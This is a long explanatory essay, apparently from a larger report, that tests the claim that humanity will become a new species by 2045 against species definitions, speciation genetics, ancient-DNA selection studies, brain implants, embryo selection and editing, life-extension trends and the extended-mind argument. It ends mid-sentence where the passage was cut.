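The best-known definition of a species is the biological species concept, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr popularised in 1942. It defines a species as a group of populations whose members can have fertile offspring with each other but not with outsiders. Biologists call the barrier to outsiders reproductive isolation. Two groups can look very different and still be one species, like Great Danes and spaniels. The concept doesn't work for organisms that reproduce without mates, such as bacteria, and it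 is hard to apply to fossils.

The phylogenetic species concept defines a species as the smallest group whose members share an ancestor and an inherited feature that distinguishes them from all other organisms. Zoologists who use this concept divide the same animals into more species. A 2011 reclassification on this basis raised the number of species of cattle, antelopes, sheep and goats from 143 to 279.

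Under the ecological concept, a species is a lineage that evolves separately from other lineages and has its own niche, meaning its own way of getting food, space and shelter.

A chronospecies is a named stretch of a lineage that changes over time without splitting. If the latest fossils in a lineage look as different from the earliest as two living species do from each other, palaeontologists may give them separate names. Every generation could have bred with its parents' generation, so the boundary is a convention. A chronospecies is the closest match to the idea that humanity as a whole will turn into a new species.

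### Five test cases

The table applies each definition to the same question: would these beings be a separate species from *Homo sapiens*?

| Case | Biological | Phylogenetic | Ecological | Chronospecies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Borderline | Yes | Disputed | No, they were a side branch |
| Gene-edited people who still have children with everyone else | No | No | No | Only if the edits reach everyone and change people greatly |
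| A Mars colony with no visitors for a very long time | Yes, once its people cannot have children with people from Earth | Yes, probably much sooner | Yes, if it has its own way of living | No, because the lineage has split |
| A person with a brain implant | No | No | No | No |
| An uploaded mind that does not reproduce | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Neanderthals are the hardest case to classify. Their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago, yet the two groups had children together around 50,000 years ago. Most people with ancestors from outside Africa carry 1% to 2% Neanderthal DNA, so some of those children had children themselves. But living people have unusually little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome, which may mean that the sons of mixed couples were often infertile. If so, the two groups had partly lost the ability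 to interbreed.

The idea that Neanderthals were a separate branch is open to question. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026), the geneticist David Reich proposed that a small population near the Caucasus invented a new stone technology about 300,000 years ago and spread. Those who entered Europe mixed with the people already there until local genes had largely replaced their own, and became Neanderthals, while those who entered Africa mixed with different local people and became modern humans. The proposal is unorthodox, but the evidence for a partial barrier to interbreeding doesn't depend on it.

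An embryo edit passes to later generations, but if edited people have children with unedited people, about half the children in each family inherit it. The edit then spreads or dies out within the general population, and no separate species forms. Implants are even further from creating a new species, because children don't inherit them.

Species definitions classify lineages, so they don't apply to a single uploaded mind, which has no biological parents and no offspring. Biology can't settle whether such a mind would be human.

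### How one species becomes two

New species usually form after part of a population becomes isolated. According to Scientific American's *The Future of Man*, each new species in the human family arose when a small group lost contact with the main population for many generations and faced unfamiliar conditions. Eventually its members could no longer reproduce with the parent population. Modern humans settled nearly every continent without splitting into separate species, because distant groups kept just enough contact.

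A barrier to interbreeding can form even if natural selection doesn't favour it. Suppose everyone starts with gene versions a and b. In one population, a new version A replaces a and works well with b. In another, B replaces b and works well with a. A mixed child can inherit A and B together, a new combination that may not work. With 10 such differences there are 45 untested pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950, so incompatibility builds up slowly at first and then much faster.

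Regular interbreeding, which biologists call gene flow, prevents this. If people move between the populations, some children inherit both A and B from the start, and a version that works badly with the other has little chance of becoming common.

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how little movement is enough. His measure FST is the share of all genetic variation that comes from differences between populations, from 0 for none to 1 for complete separation. Let N be the number of people in each population and m the share of them who are migrants in each generation. Chance makes the populations drift apart at a rate of (1 − FST)/(2N) per generation, and migration pulls them back together at a rate of 2m·FST. When the two rates balance,

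FST = 1/(4Nm + 1)

Nm is the number of migrants per generation. One migrant gives 0.2, ten give 0.024 and a hundred give about 0.0025. For a given number of migrants, the size of the populations makes no difference, because chance has less effect in a large population and so a smaller proportion of migrants is enough to counter it.

The formula assumes many populations of equal size that have exchanged people for a long time, so it gives only a rough guide to real history. It also applies only to genes that make no difference to survival. A gene with a strong local advantage can stay common in one place despite migration, as the gene for digesting milk in adulthood has in northern Europe. Populations can therefore differ sharply in a few genes and remain one species.

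### Nineteen years and a million

Mammal populations usually have to live apart for more than a million years before they can no longer have fertile offspring together. Geneticists commonly count 29 years to a human generation, so a million years is more than 34,000 generations. Kurzweil's date is 19 years away, about two thirds of one generation.

Everyone who will be 19 or older in 2045 is already alive. Any change in adults by then must happen to people who are living now, and their children will not inherit it unless it reaches their eggs or sperm.

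Complete isolation on Mars would not speed up speciation much. If a colony of 10,000 people had no contact with Earth for a thousand years, or about 35 generations, chance would produce a genetic divergence of 35/20,000, or just under 0.002. Populations from different continents today typically differ by 0.1 to 0.15. A colony of 100 would reach about 0.16, but by then its people would be more inbred than the children of an uncle and niece. Natural selection from low gravity and radiation would add to the divergence, but forming a new species would still require most of a million years without contact between the planets.

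The fastest natural exceptions involve rearranged chromosomes. House mice reached Madeira with human settlers at most about a thousand years ago, and chromosome fusions have since reduced the count in some populations there from 40 to as few as 22. Mice with different fusions often have trouble breeding with each other. But because mice breed so quickly, these changes still took more than a thousand generations, which for people would be at least 29,000 years.

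### Has human evolution itself sped up?

Human genetic change may have become much faster, and some writers treat this as part of the same acceleration as technology. *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (Hawks, Wang, Cochran and colleagues, 2007) reported that natural selection had sped up greatly over the past 40,000 years.

When a useful new mutation spreads quickly, the neighbouring stretch of DNA spreads with it. Shuffling of DNA between chromosomes shortens that stretch over the generations, so its length gives the mutation's approximate age. In the essay *our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks reports more than 3,000 such variants in a West African sample, more than 2,800 in Europeans and more than 2,300 in East Asians. Most of the variants were young.

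Hawks and his colleagues estimated that recent human evolution had produced about one adaptive change every two years. Humans and chimpanzees have had about 12 million years of separate evolution between them, counting both lineages, so at that rate they would differ by about 6 million adaptive changes. Their proteins differ in only about 40,000 places, and perhaps a third of those differences are adaptive. Constant selection at the recent rate would also have removed more than nine tenths of the genetic variation that people have today. Hawks concluded that the pace of adaptive change had risen about a hundredfold.

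His explanation resembles Kremer's account of invention. A larger population produces more mutations, just as it produces more ideas, and farming, cities and new diseases made more of those mutations useful. Most useful mutations still disappear by chance. A new one that raises its carrier's reproductive success by 5% has about a one in ten chance of spreading.

In a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, Hawks claimed that people today differ more from people of 5,000 years ago than those people differed from Neanderthals. The claim might be defensible for recent adaptive changes, but it is wrong for the genome as a whole, because the Neanderthal line had been separate for more than a hundred times as long.

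Critics doubted that the early methods could tell selection apart from migration and population growth. *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* (Coop, Pickrell and colleagues, 2009) found that the average genetic difference between two populations strongly predicted their most extreme differences. This suggests that ordinary ancestry shapes even the variants that look most like products of selection. Hawks has since acknowledged that population history might have inflated his estimate. He adds that his method missed any selection on old mutations, which would have made the estimate too low.

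Ancient DNA is a more direct test because it shows how common a variant was at different dates. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years with 6,438 living people. For each variant, they tested whether its frequency had moved steadily in one direction by more than migration and kinship could explain. They found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of selection, and estimated that there were at least 3,800 under selection in all. Selection on variants linked to immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming.

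In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks welcomed this as confirmation. The new total would cover about a sixth of protein-coding genes, close to his 2007 estimate of a seventh. But he attributed the speed-up to new mutations, and at most a third of the cases in the ancient DNA fit that explanation. In the rest, selection acted on variants that people had carried for much longer.

Several other results weaken the case for a lasting acceleration:

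- The count depends on the threshold. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 24 clear cases in Europe, 4 in East Asia, 3 in the Americas and none in Africa or South Asia. They attribute most of the gap in Europe to stricter standards, and their tests had little power elsewhere.
- Selection often reversed. One variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%. Akbari and colleagues consider such changes the simplest explanation for why so much selection has left so few complete differences between continents. If they are right, selection may have been common in earlier periods too, without leaving much trace.
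- Some of it has faded. Colbran and colleagues found that selection for milk digestion in Europe dropped off during the past 100 generations. Akbari's group found that combinations of variants associated today with schooling and intelligence scores stopped rising about 2,000 years ago.

Selection was also a minor cause of genetic change overall. Akbari and colleagues attribute about 2% of changes in the frequency of genetic variants to directional selection. *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* (Simon and Coop, 2024) traced most of the genetic change in ancient Britain and Bohemia to migration, and much of the rest to chance. The review *Not by Selection Alone* compares these two findings. They are compatible, because 2% of a very large amount of change can still involve thousands of genes.

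The rise in variants associated with test scores, which got most of the press attention, amounted to about three quarters of a standard deviation in ten thousand years. That is well within the range of people alive today. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, the rise does not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter, since nobody knows what those variants did for people without schools.

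Even strong selection is slow on the timescale of Kurzweil's forecast. The typical selected variant in Akbari's data has a selection strength of 0.86%. At that strength, a variant carried by 10% of chromosomes would rise to 10.03% in the 19 years to 2045, and to 33% in ten thousand years. Going from 1% to 99% would take about 62,000 years.

Humans are still evolving, although the geneticist Steve Jones argued in 2002 that human evolution had practically stopped, at least in rich countries, because nearly everyone there now survives to have children. Selection can also act through how many children people have, and in Iceland over the past century it reduced the frequency of genetic variants associated with more schooling. But neither the current pace of evolution nor a pace a hundred times that of the distant past could produce a new species this century.

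### Could technology split the species?

The molecular biologist Lee Silver described the best-known scenario in *Remaking Eden* (1997). He imagined the United States in 2350, where about a tenth of the population, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that their families have added over generations. The GenRich run business, science and the media, while the "Naturals" do low-paid work. Silver expected people to marry within their own class and the two classes eventually to become separate species.

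In *When Paths Diverge* (2015), the filmmaker Xenopoulos fears that if only the wealthy can afford to improve their bodies, an enhanced elite may one day leave everyone else behind on an exhausted planet. He draws on the economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that wealth tends to grow faster than the economy and so collects in the hands of those who already have it.

The argument has four premises:

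1. Parents will be able to give their children large, inherited improvements.
2. For many generations, only the rich will have access to them.
3. The enhanced and the unenhanced will stop having children together.
4. The separation will last until they no longer can.

The first premise is uncertain, mainly because most of the traits that parents care about depend on very many genes. The selection signal for intelligence scores and related traits disappeared from Akbari's data only after the researchers removed between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome. Most genes also have several functions, according to Scientific American, so a change that helps one trait can harm another. These obstacles to engineering may not be permanent, especially if AI improves the predictions.

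The rich could plausibly keep genetic enhancement to themselves for a while. In vitro fertilisation still costs more than $10,000 per attempt in the United States, over forty years after the first IVF birth, because it needs skilled labour. But DNA sequencing has become far cheaper since 2001, and governments that pay for vaccines and schools might also pay for an improvement that made citizens healthier or more productive. Piketty's figures describe the distribution of wealth, but they don't show that one class can keep a technology to itself for centuries. Silver's scenario requires exclusive access for far longer than that.

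The third premise requires much more than social prejudice. Many communities in India have married mostly among themselves for well over a thousand years. Geneticists can see the effect in these communities' DNA, but their members can still have children with anyone else. Silver's GenRich would number about 30 million. If one GenRich parent in 300,000 came from outside the class, that would be a hundred migrants per generation, and Wright's formula gives an FST of about 0.0025. Scientific American's scenario, in which children with an IQ of 150 and a lifespan of 150 years keep to themselves until their genes drift apart, has the same weakness, and drift in a group of millions is extremely slow even if nobody marries out.

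The edited genes are an exception. Parents could add the same edits in every generation faster than mixed marriages diluted them, so the two classes could differ greatly in a few hundred genes and would then resemble two breeds of dog.

The fourth premise fails on any ordinary timetable, but engineers might be able to create a reproductive barrier sooner. In 2018, geneticists fused the 16 chromosomes of baker's yeast into eight, and the resulting strain could no longer reproduce sexually with normal yeast. A similar barrier between groups of people is conceivable, but parents would have to choose it knowing that their children could have families only with a small minority. Anyone able to rebuild chromosomes could probably also help a mixed couple have a child. The only credible fast route to a new human species is therefore a deliberate, permanent barrier, which would be a political decision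 more than a result of accelerating technology.

Xenopoulos's version in which the elite leaves the planet makes the third premise more plausible, because distance rather than prejudice would keep the groups apart. It would not speed up the process in the fourth premise.

### Replacement, and new names for old humans

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks *Homo sapiens* could come to an end through genetic engineering, the joining of bodies and machines, or life that is not organic at all, as he wrote in the last chapter of *Sapiens* (2014 in English). In *Homo Deus* (2016) he argued that nobody would have to decide on this. Doctors develop treatments for the sick, healthy people ask for them too, and the standard for a normal person rises. In a 2018 speech he predicted that beings more different from us than we are from Neanderthals or chimpanzees would dominate the Earth within a century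 or two.

Harari's claim that healing leads to improvement is well supported, since cosmetic surgery grew partly out of the repair of soldiers' faces in the First World War. His claim that improvement leads to the end of a species is weaker. If people keep having children together while everyone's abilities rise, they remain one species under three of the four definitions. Under the fourth, later scientists could classify them as a new chronospecies, but would need a large inherited change in the body to justify it. The comparison with Neanderthals, which Morris also used, is less dramatic than it sounds, because our ancestors had children with them.

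A machine takeover would not turn *Homo sapiens* into a new species. Scientific American quotes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which uploaded minds copy themselves, then break into separate mental parts that cooperate and outcompete whole minds until none like ours remain. The scenario requires uploading to work, copying to take few resources, and competition to continue without limits set by people. If all of that happened, humans would have died out and something else would be using their resources.

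A looser use of the word "species" doesn't require such an event. The writer Juan Enriquez, whom Xenopoulos cites, calls the coming human *Homo evolutis*, a hominid that deliberately controls the evolution of its own and other species. He supports this by claiming that cultural evolution has run up to a hundred times faster in the past ten thousand years. That figure matches Hawks's estimate, but Hawks was estimating genetic evolution. Farmers have also controlled the evolution of wheat and cattle for most of that period, so humans met the part of Enriquez's definition about other species thousands of years ago.

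### Kurzweil on staying human

Kurzweil himself does not predict a new species. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that future machines will be human even if they are not biological, and that the intelligence to come will still represent human civilisation. He considers the drive to go beyond present limits distinctively human. In a 2006 interview quoted by Xenopoulos, he said, "We have not stayed within the limitations of our biology," and gave the examples of people leaving the ground and then the planet. On this view, a person whose thinking happens mostly in a computer is still human, and has gone beyond a biological limit as the first person to fly did.

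Kurzweil's definition of humanity is consistent, and it avoids the error of treating an implant as a change of species. But it defines humans by their wish to improve themselves, so no change in the body could make them a different species. Writers who forecast a new species by 2045 are therefore adding their own claim to Kurzweil's date. The definition would also include a machine that wanted to improve itself, and it fits awkwardly with people who are content as they are. Biologists would not accept it as a definition of *Homo sapiens*.

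## How far technology has altered human bodies and brains

The claim's third premise requires a real change in what people's bodies and minds can do. Three kinds of technology could plausibly cause one: implants that connect brains to computers, changes to embryos, and medicine that lengthens life. So far, the number of people they have reached ranges from three children with edited genes to almost everyone alive.

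### How a brain implant reads intentions

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses. Cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire when a paralysed person tries to move, even if the signals no longer reach the muscles. A brain–computer interface (BCI) picks up this activity through electrodes, and a program called a decoder turns it into commands for a machine.

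The simplest decoder is a weighted sum. The sideways speed of a cursor is

v = w1·(f1 − b1) + w2·(f2 − b2) + …

where f is how often each cell fires, b is how often it fires at rest, and w is its weight. For example, a cell might fire 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when its owner tries to move right and 10 times when they try to move left. A positive weight on that cell pushes the cursor in the intended direction. To find the weights, the computer moves a cursor while the person imagines following it, and records which cells respond. The signals drift over days, so users have to repeat this calibration.

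Electrodes inside the brain can record individual cells, but a surgeon has to open the skull to place them. Electrodes farther away are safer but record only the combined activity of many cells.

| Device | Where the electrodes sit | People by late 2026 | What it does for them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | On threads in the brain | More than 30 | Control of a cursor, phone or robotic arm | US approval for a pivotal trial, November 2026 |
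| Neuracle NEO | On the brain's outer membrane | 36 in trials, plus the first customers | Grasping with an air-powered glove | On sale in China since March 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein beside the motor cortex | 10 with the first version | Clicking, messages, online shopping | Second version paused, November 2026 |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the brain | First long-term user in June 2026 | Synthesised speech and text messages | Early trial |

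The Neuralink figures come from Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and the Chinese figures from Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. Paradromics (2026) announced its own figures. The Synchron figures come from *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT that attributes the pause to a faulty cable between the implant and its electronics.

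### How many people have one

The number of people with implanted brain-computer interfaces depends on what counts. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* cites one review that found 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another with looser criteria that found 214. In April 2025, the Genetic Literacy Project's *100 people globally use brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials* put the number in trials at about 100. A few hundred people at most have ever had such an implant, whereas about a million have cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve and have been on sale since the 1980s.

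Research on implantable brain–computer interfaces has increased, with nearly half of the 112 studies in the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* appearing in 2020 or later. Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal reported in *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* that no regulator had approved an implant after a quarter of a century of trials. China has since approved NEO, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026).

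Neuralink's expansion has not sped up over the past year. It had 12 users in September 2025 and 21 in late January 2026, or about two more a month. It then took until November to pass 30, or roughly one more a month, unless "30+" means a much larger number. Musk, the company's co-founder, forecast in July 2024 that a thousand patients would have the implant by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

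Brain implants can matter a great deal to the people who have them. Paradromics reports that its first user, a woman in her sixties whose illness has badly damaged her speech, talked to her grandchildren by phone through the system. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people in another trial who typed by trying to move their fingers. The faster one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. In *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, Zhang et al. (2026) used AI to cut the share of wrong words in one kind of speech decoder from about 25% to 10%.

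### Has an implant enhanced a healthy person?

Nobody has demonstrated that a brain implant can enhance a healthy person. Every trial on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page is for people with paralysis, severe speech loss or blindness. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to become one, and Paradromics includes "enhance" in its description of its goals, but neither company has tried to enhance healthy people.

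A few healthy people have experimented on themselves. Phil Kennedy, a neurologist who had pioneered brain implants for paralysed patients, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain in 2014. He woke up unable to speak properly, recovered, recorded signals for a few weeks, and then had the electronics removed. He collected useful data but gained no new ability.

Brain scanners avoid the surgery that implants require, but they do not yet offer healthy people anything either. Meta trained a decoder on nine volunteers who each typed for ten hours inside a machine that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The decoder reconstructs sentences from brain activity. It is meant to help people with brain injuries communicate, and it gives no new ability to people who, like the volunteers, can already type.

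Speed is the measure on which implants come closest to beating ordinary people. Researchers ask users to select targets on a grid and calculate

bits per second = log2(N − 1) × (right − wrong selections) / seconds

where N is the number of targets. On a grid of 900, a correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives the results of a 2017 Stanford study, in which three people reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. In October 2026, Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32, according to iXBT's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). The company puts able-bodied people with a mouse at 8 to 10 on average, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports.

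If the figures are comparable, the best user of this implant now points faster than most people do by hand. This is a real but narrow achievement, and the company measured it itself. The two records imply growth of about 13% a year, but two data points are too few to show whether the pace is rising.

The speed of human thought may also limit how fast people can communicate through brain implants. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in 2024 that typing, speaking and playing video games all run at roughly 10 bits per second, and argued that this is how fast people think and decide. If they are right, a faster connection to the brain would not help. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its device, but that test recorded the brains of sheep as they listened to tones. It measured how much information the electrodes could carry, not how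 fast a person could communicate through them.

### The distance to Kurzweil's nanobots

Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the neocortex, the outer layer responsible for thinking, to computers. The closest existing device is Synchron's Stentrode, a metal mesh with 16 electrodes that reaches the brain through a vein in the neck and stays in a large vein there.

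Electrode counts give a rough idea of the gap. The array that researchers first implanted in 2004 had 96 electrodes, according to the review *Brain-computer interface*, and Neuralink's has 1,024, which is one doubling about every six years. At that pace, it would take about 140 years to have one electrode for each of the neocortex's roughly 16 billion nerve cells. A useful link may need far fewer electrodes, and a new method could break the trend. But there is no trend in the data that would lead to Kurzweil's nanobots by the 2030s.

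Others hope to copy the mind instead of using an implant. According to Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Altman wrote in 2017 that people's best chance of surviving superintelligent machines was to "merge" with them, and he has signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain for uploading. In 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has 86 billion, and even a complete wiring diagram of it would be far from a working mind.

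### Choosing embryos

The second route changes children instead of adults. In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and some companies now rank them by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) notes that companies already screen for IQ and height as well as disease. The first child whose parents are known to have chosen an embryo this way was born in 2020, and no public register records how many others there are.

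The expected gain from picking the best of n embryos is

gain = m(n) × SD × √(R²/2)

SD is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the variation between people that the score accounts for. The 2 is there because siblings differ, on average, in only half of the inherited variation. The factor m(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws is above the average: 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

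| Embryos | IQ gain if R² = 5% | IQ gain if R² = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 10.3 points |

These figures are optimistic. Many embryos never become babies, and scores for intelligence partly reflect upbringing, so they distinguish siblings less well than strangers. In 2019, a group led by the geneticist Shai Carmi estimated that choosing among ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. The group also found that, in 28 large families with grown-up children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven.

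More accurate genetic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection, and so would a way of making eggs from skin cells, which could give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from. But selection creates no new capacity, because it adds nothing to the parents' genes and only raises the odds of a child they could have had by chance.

### Editing embryos

Editing embryos can add variants that neither parent has. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed in 2019. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and nobody has shown that the girls are resistant. He Jiankui went to prison for three years. Eight years after his announcement, these three children are still the only publicly known people born from edited embryos.

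The tools have improved. CRISPR, the method He used, cuts through both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried it in 2020 on a mutation that causes blindness, the repair worked in only about half of the embryos, and others lost long stretches of DNA or the whole chromosome. *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies* (Brown, 2026) describes the group's next attempt, published in June 2026 before peer review. It used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The researchers changed genes that affect cholesterol and blood without the earlier damage, but many embryos were mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells.

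Larger changes would need many edits at once. In January 2025, the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues modelled in *Nature* what would happen if embryos received the protective version of ten important variants. They assumed that a disease appears when a person's total risk passes a threshold. In the model, coronary artery disease fell from about 6% of people to 0.1%, and depression from 15% to 9%. If risk follows a normal bell curve, the ten edits shift a person's risk by about 1.5 standard deviations for coronary artery disease and 0.3 for depression.

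Carmi, the law professor Henry Greely and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that the prediction was far too optimistic. Genetic studies usually identify a region of DNA linked to a disease, often without showing which variant in it is responsible, so some of the ten edits would do nothing. Others might raise the risk of a different disease, and each edit adds a chance of error. Visscher's group accepted that nobody can do this yet and thought it might take a few decades. The two groups disagree mostly about how soon geneticists will identify the causal variants, which AI might speed up.

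Brown dismisses the fear of engineered superbabies because intelligence and athletic ability depend on many genes. That argument is good for the next ten years but weaker over fifty, since Visscher's paper is about how to change many genes.

At least two American startups, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, are working towards embryo editing. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR she is interested only in preventing inherited disease. The gene-editing researcher Fyodor Urnov thinks the companies' real aim is to improve babies. For now, neither can offer a pregnancy from an edited embryo in the United States, because Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider trials of such pregnancies. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none that explicitly allowed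 them. The bioethicist Alta Charo worries that clinics will open wherever the rules are loosest.

### Life expectancy

Longer life is the one change that has reached most of humanity. Global average life expectancy at birth rose from about 46 years in 1950 to 73 today. In 2002, the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about two and a half years per decade since 1840, a nearly constant rate with no acceleration.

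The rise in life expectancy has since slowed. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) covers the eight countries with the longest-lived people, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years, but more slowly after 2010. The paper concludes that, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. In the United States, life expectancy in 2024 was about 79 years, almost the same as in 2014.

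The gains shrink because an adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the death rate at every age therefore gives a 68-year-old the same risk a 60-year-old used to have, and adds only about eight years of life. The table uses this rule to convert falling death rates into added years of life.

| Fall in death rates at every age, per year | Gain in life expectancy per decade |
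|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 years |
| 2% | 2.3 years |
| 2.6% | 3 years, Olshansky's definition of radical life extension |
| 8.3% | 10 years |

The last row is "longevity escape velocity", which the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised in 2004. If death rates fell by 8.3% a year, a person's risk of dying would stay constant as they aged. Kurzweil expects people who take good care of their health to reach this point by about 2030. The average gain in Olshansky's longest-lived populations corresponds to a fall of just under 2% a year, so death rates would have to fall more than four times as fast.

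People would still die after reaching longevity escape velocity. If the yearly risk of death for 75-year-olds stayed at 3%, half of them would die within 23 years. The record for the longest human life has not changed since 1997, when Jeanne Calment died in France at 122.

Olshansky's argument depends on ageing remaining hard to treat. Some drugs lengthen the lives of mice, so that difficulty is not necessarily permanent. But no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, and a trial that measured lifespan directly would take decades.

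### Amodei's forecast and the drug makers' reply

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted by Asimov Press, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, counting from when AI becomes "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". Business Today reports that he repeated the forecast in August 2026 and said the rate of discovery would increase tenfold or more. In a video for investors that November, he went further and predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade".

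Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* collects the drug industry's replies to Amodei's forecast. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing but was unlikely, because scientists still understand little of biology and randomised trials in people take the most time. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called the timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Both sides have a financial interest, since Amodei was selling shares and the drug makers sell the treatments that AI would replace.

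In the exchange, a user of the social network X calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs had taken an average of 14 years to go from the first human test to FDA approval. At that pace, only drugs that entered human trials by late 2022 would reach patients by late 2036. So Amodei's investor forecast requires much shorter trials, or cures that were already in testing before most of today's AI existed.

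Clinical trials can be shorter than usual. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the start of human testing. Amodei argues in his essay that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes thousands of patients to see the effect. A very effective drug does need a smaller trial, but that helps less with Alzheimer's or ageing, where patients decline slowly and researchers have to wait to see whether a treatment made a difference.

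His earlier forecast is about discoveries, so this objection weakens it less. If AI made ten times as many good drugs, companies could test them all at once, and 14 years later ten times as many would reach patients. Long trials would delay the benefits without reducing them. They would slow discovery only where each step depends on human results from the previous step, which happens often in medicine. Asimov Press describes a bottleneck earlier in the process. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells can take a week, human cells divide about once a day, and nobody knows what hundreds of genes in the best-studied bacterium do. More intelligence would help choose experiments but would not remove the need to run them.

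Curing diseases would also extend human lifespans less than people might expect. Demographers estimate that ending all cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else. In his essay, Amodei suggested that lifespans might double to about 150 years, which he considered on trend because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that increase came from fewer children dying of infections. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 by lowering death rates at every adult age would require those rates to fall about 430-fold.

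## A new kind of being without a new species

Neither human ancestry nor human bodies have changed enough to make a new species, and no technology now in use will change that by 2045. Some philosophers and biologists have argued that humanity could become a different kind of being even if all humans could still interbreed. They look for changes in where a person's mind ends, what a person can do, which systems a being depends on, and what natural selection acts on.

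### Where the mind ends

In their 1998 essay "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers think both already believed the museum was at that address, with Inga's belief in her brain and Otto's in his notebook.

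They gave four reasons why the notebook counts:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They were unsure whether the last condition was necessary.

The contact list on a phone meets all four conditions for most owners, who no longer know their friends' numbers. A chatbot's answer to a new question fails the fourth condition, because the user never held the information before. It often fails the third too, because careful users check it. By this standard many people today have extended minds, but so did anyone who relied on a diary in 1700. Clark accepted this in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), where he argued that joining tools to thought is an old and typical human habit. If he is right, people have long had extended minds,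 and the idea can't be used to date a change into something else.

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the argument. They point out that a thing can interact constantly with a mind without being part of it, so Otto's notebook may be just a very useful tool. The dispute is about whether anything that does the job of memory counts as memory, or whether it must also work the way memory in a brain does. Neither answer supports the claim that recent technology has changed human nature, because the same answer applies to paper notebooks and phones, and notebooks are much older.

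A stricter standard could separate AI from notebooks. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels at which a person and an AI system can work together:

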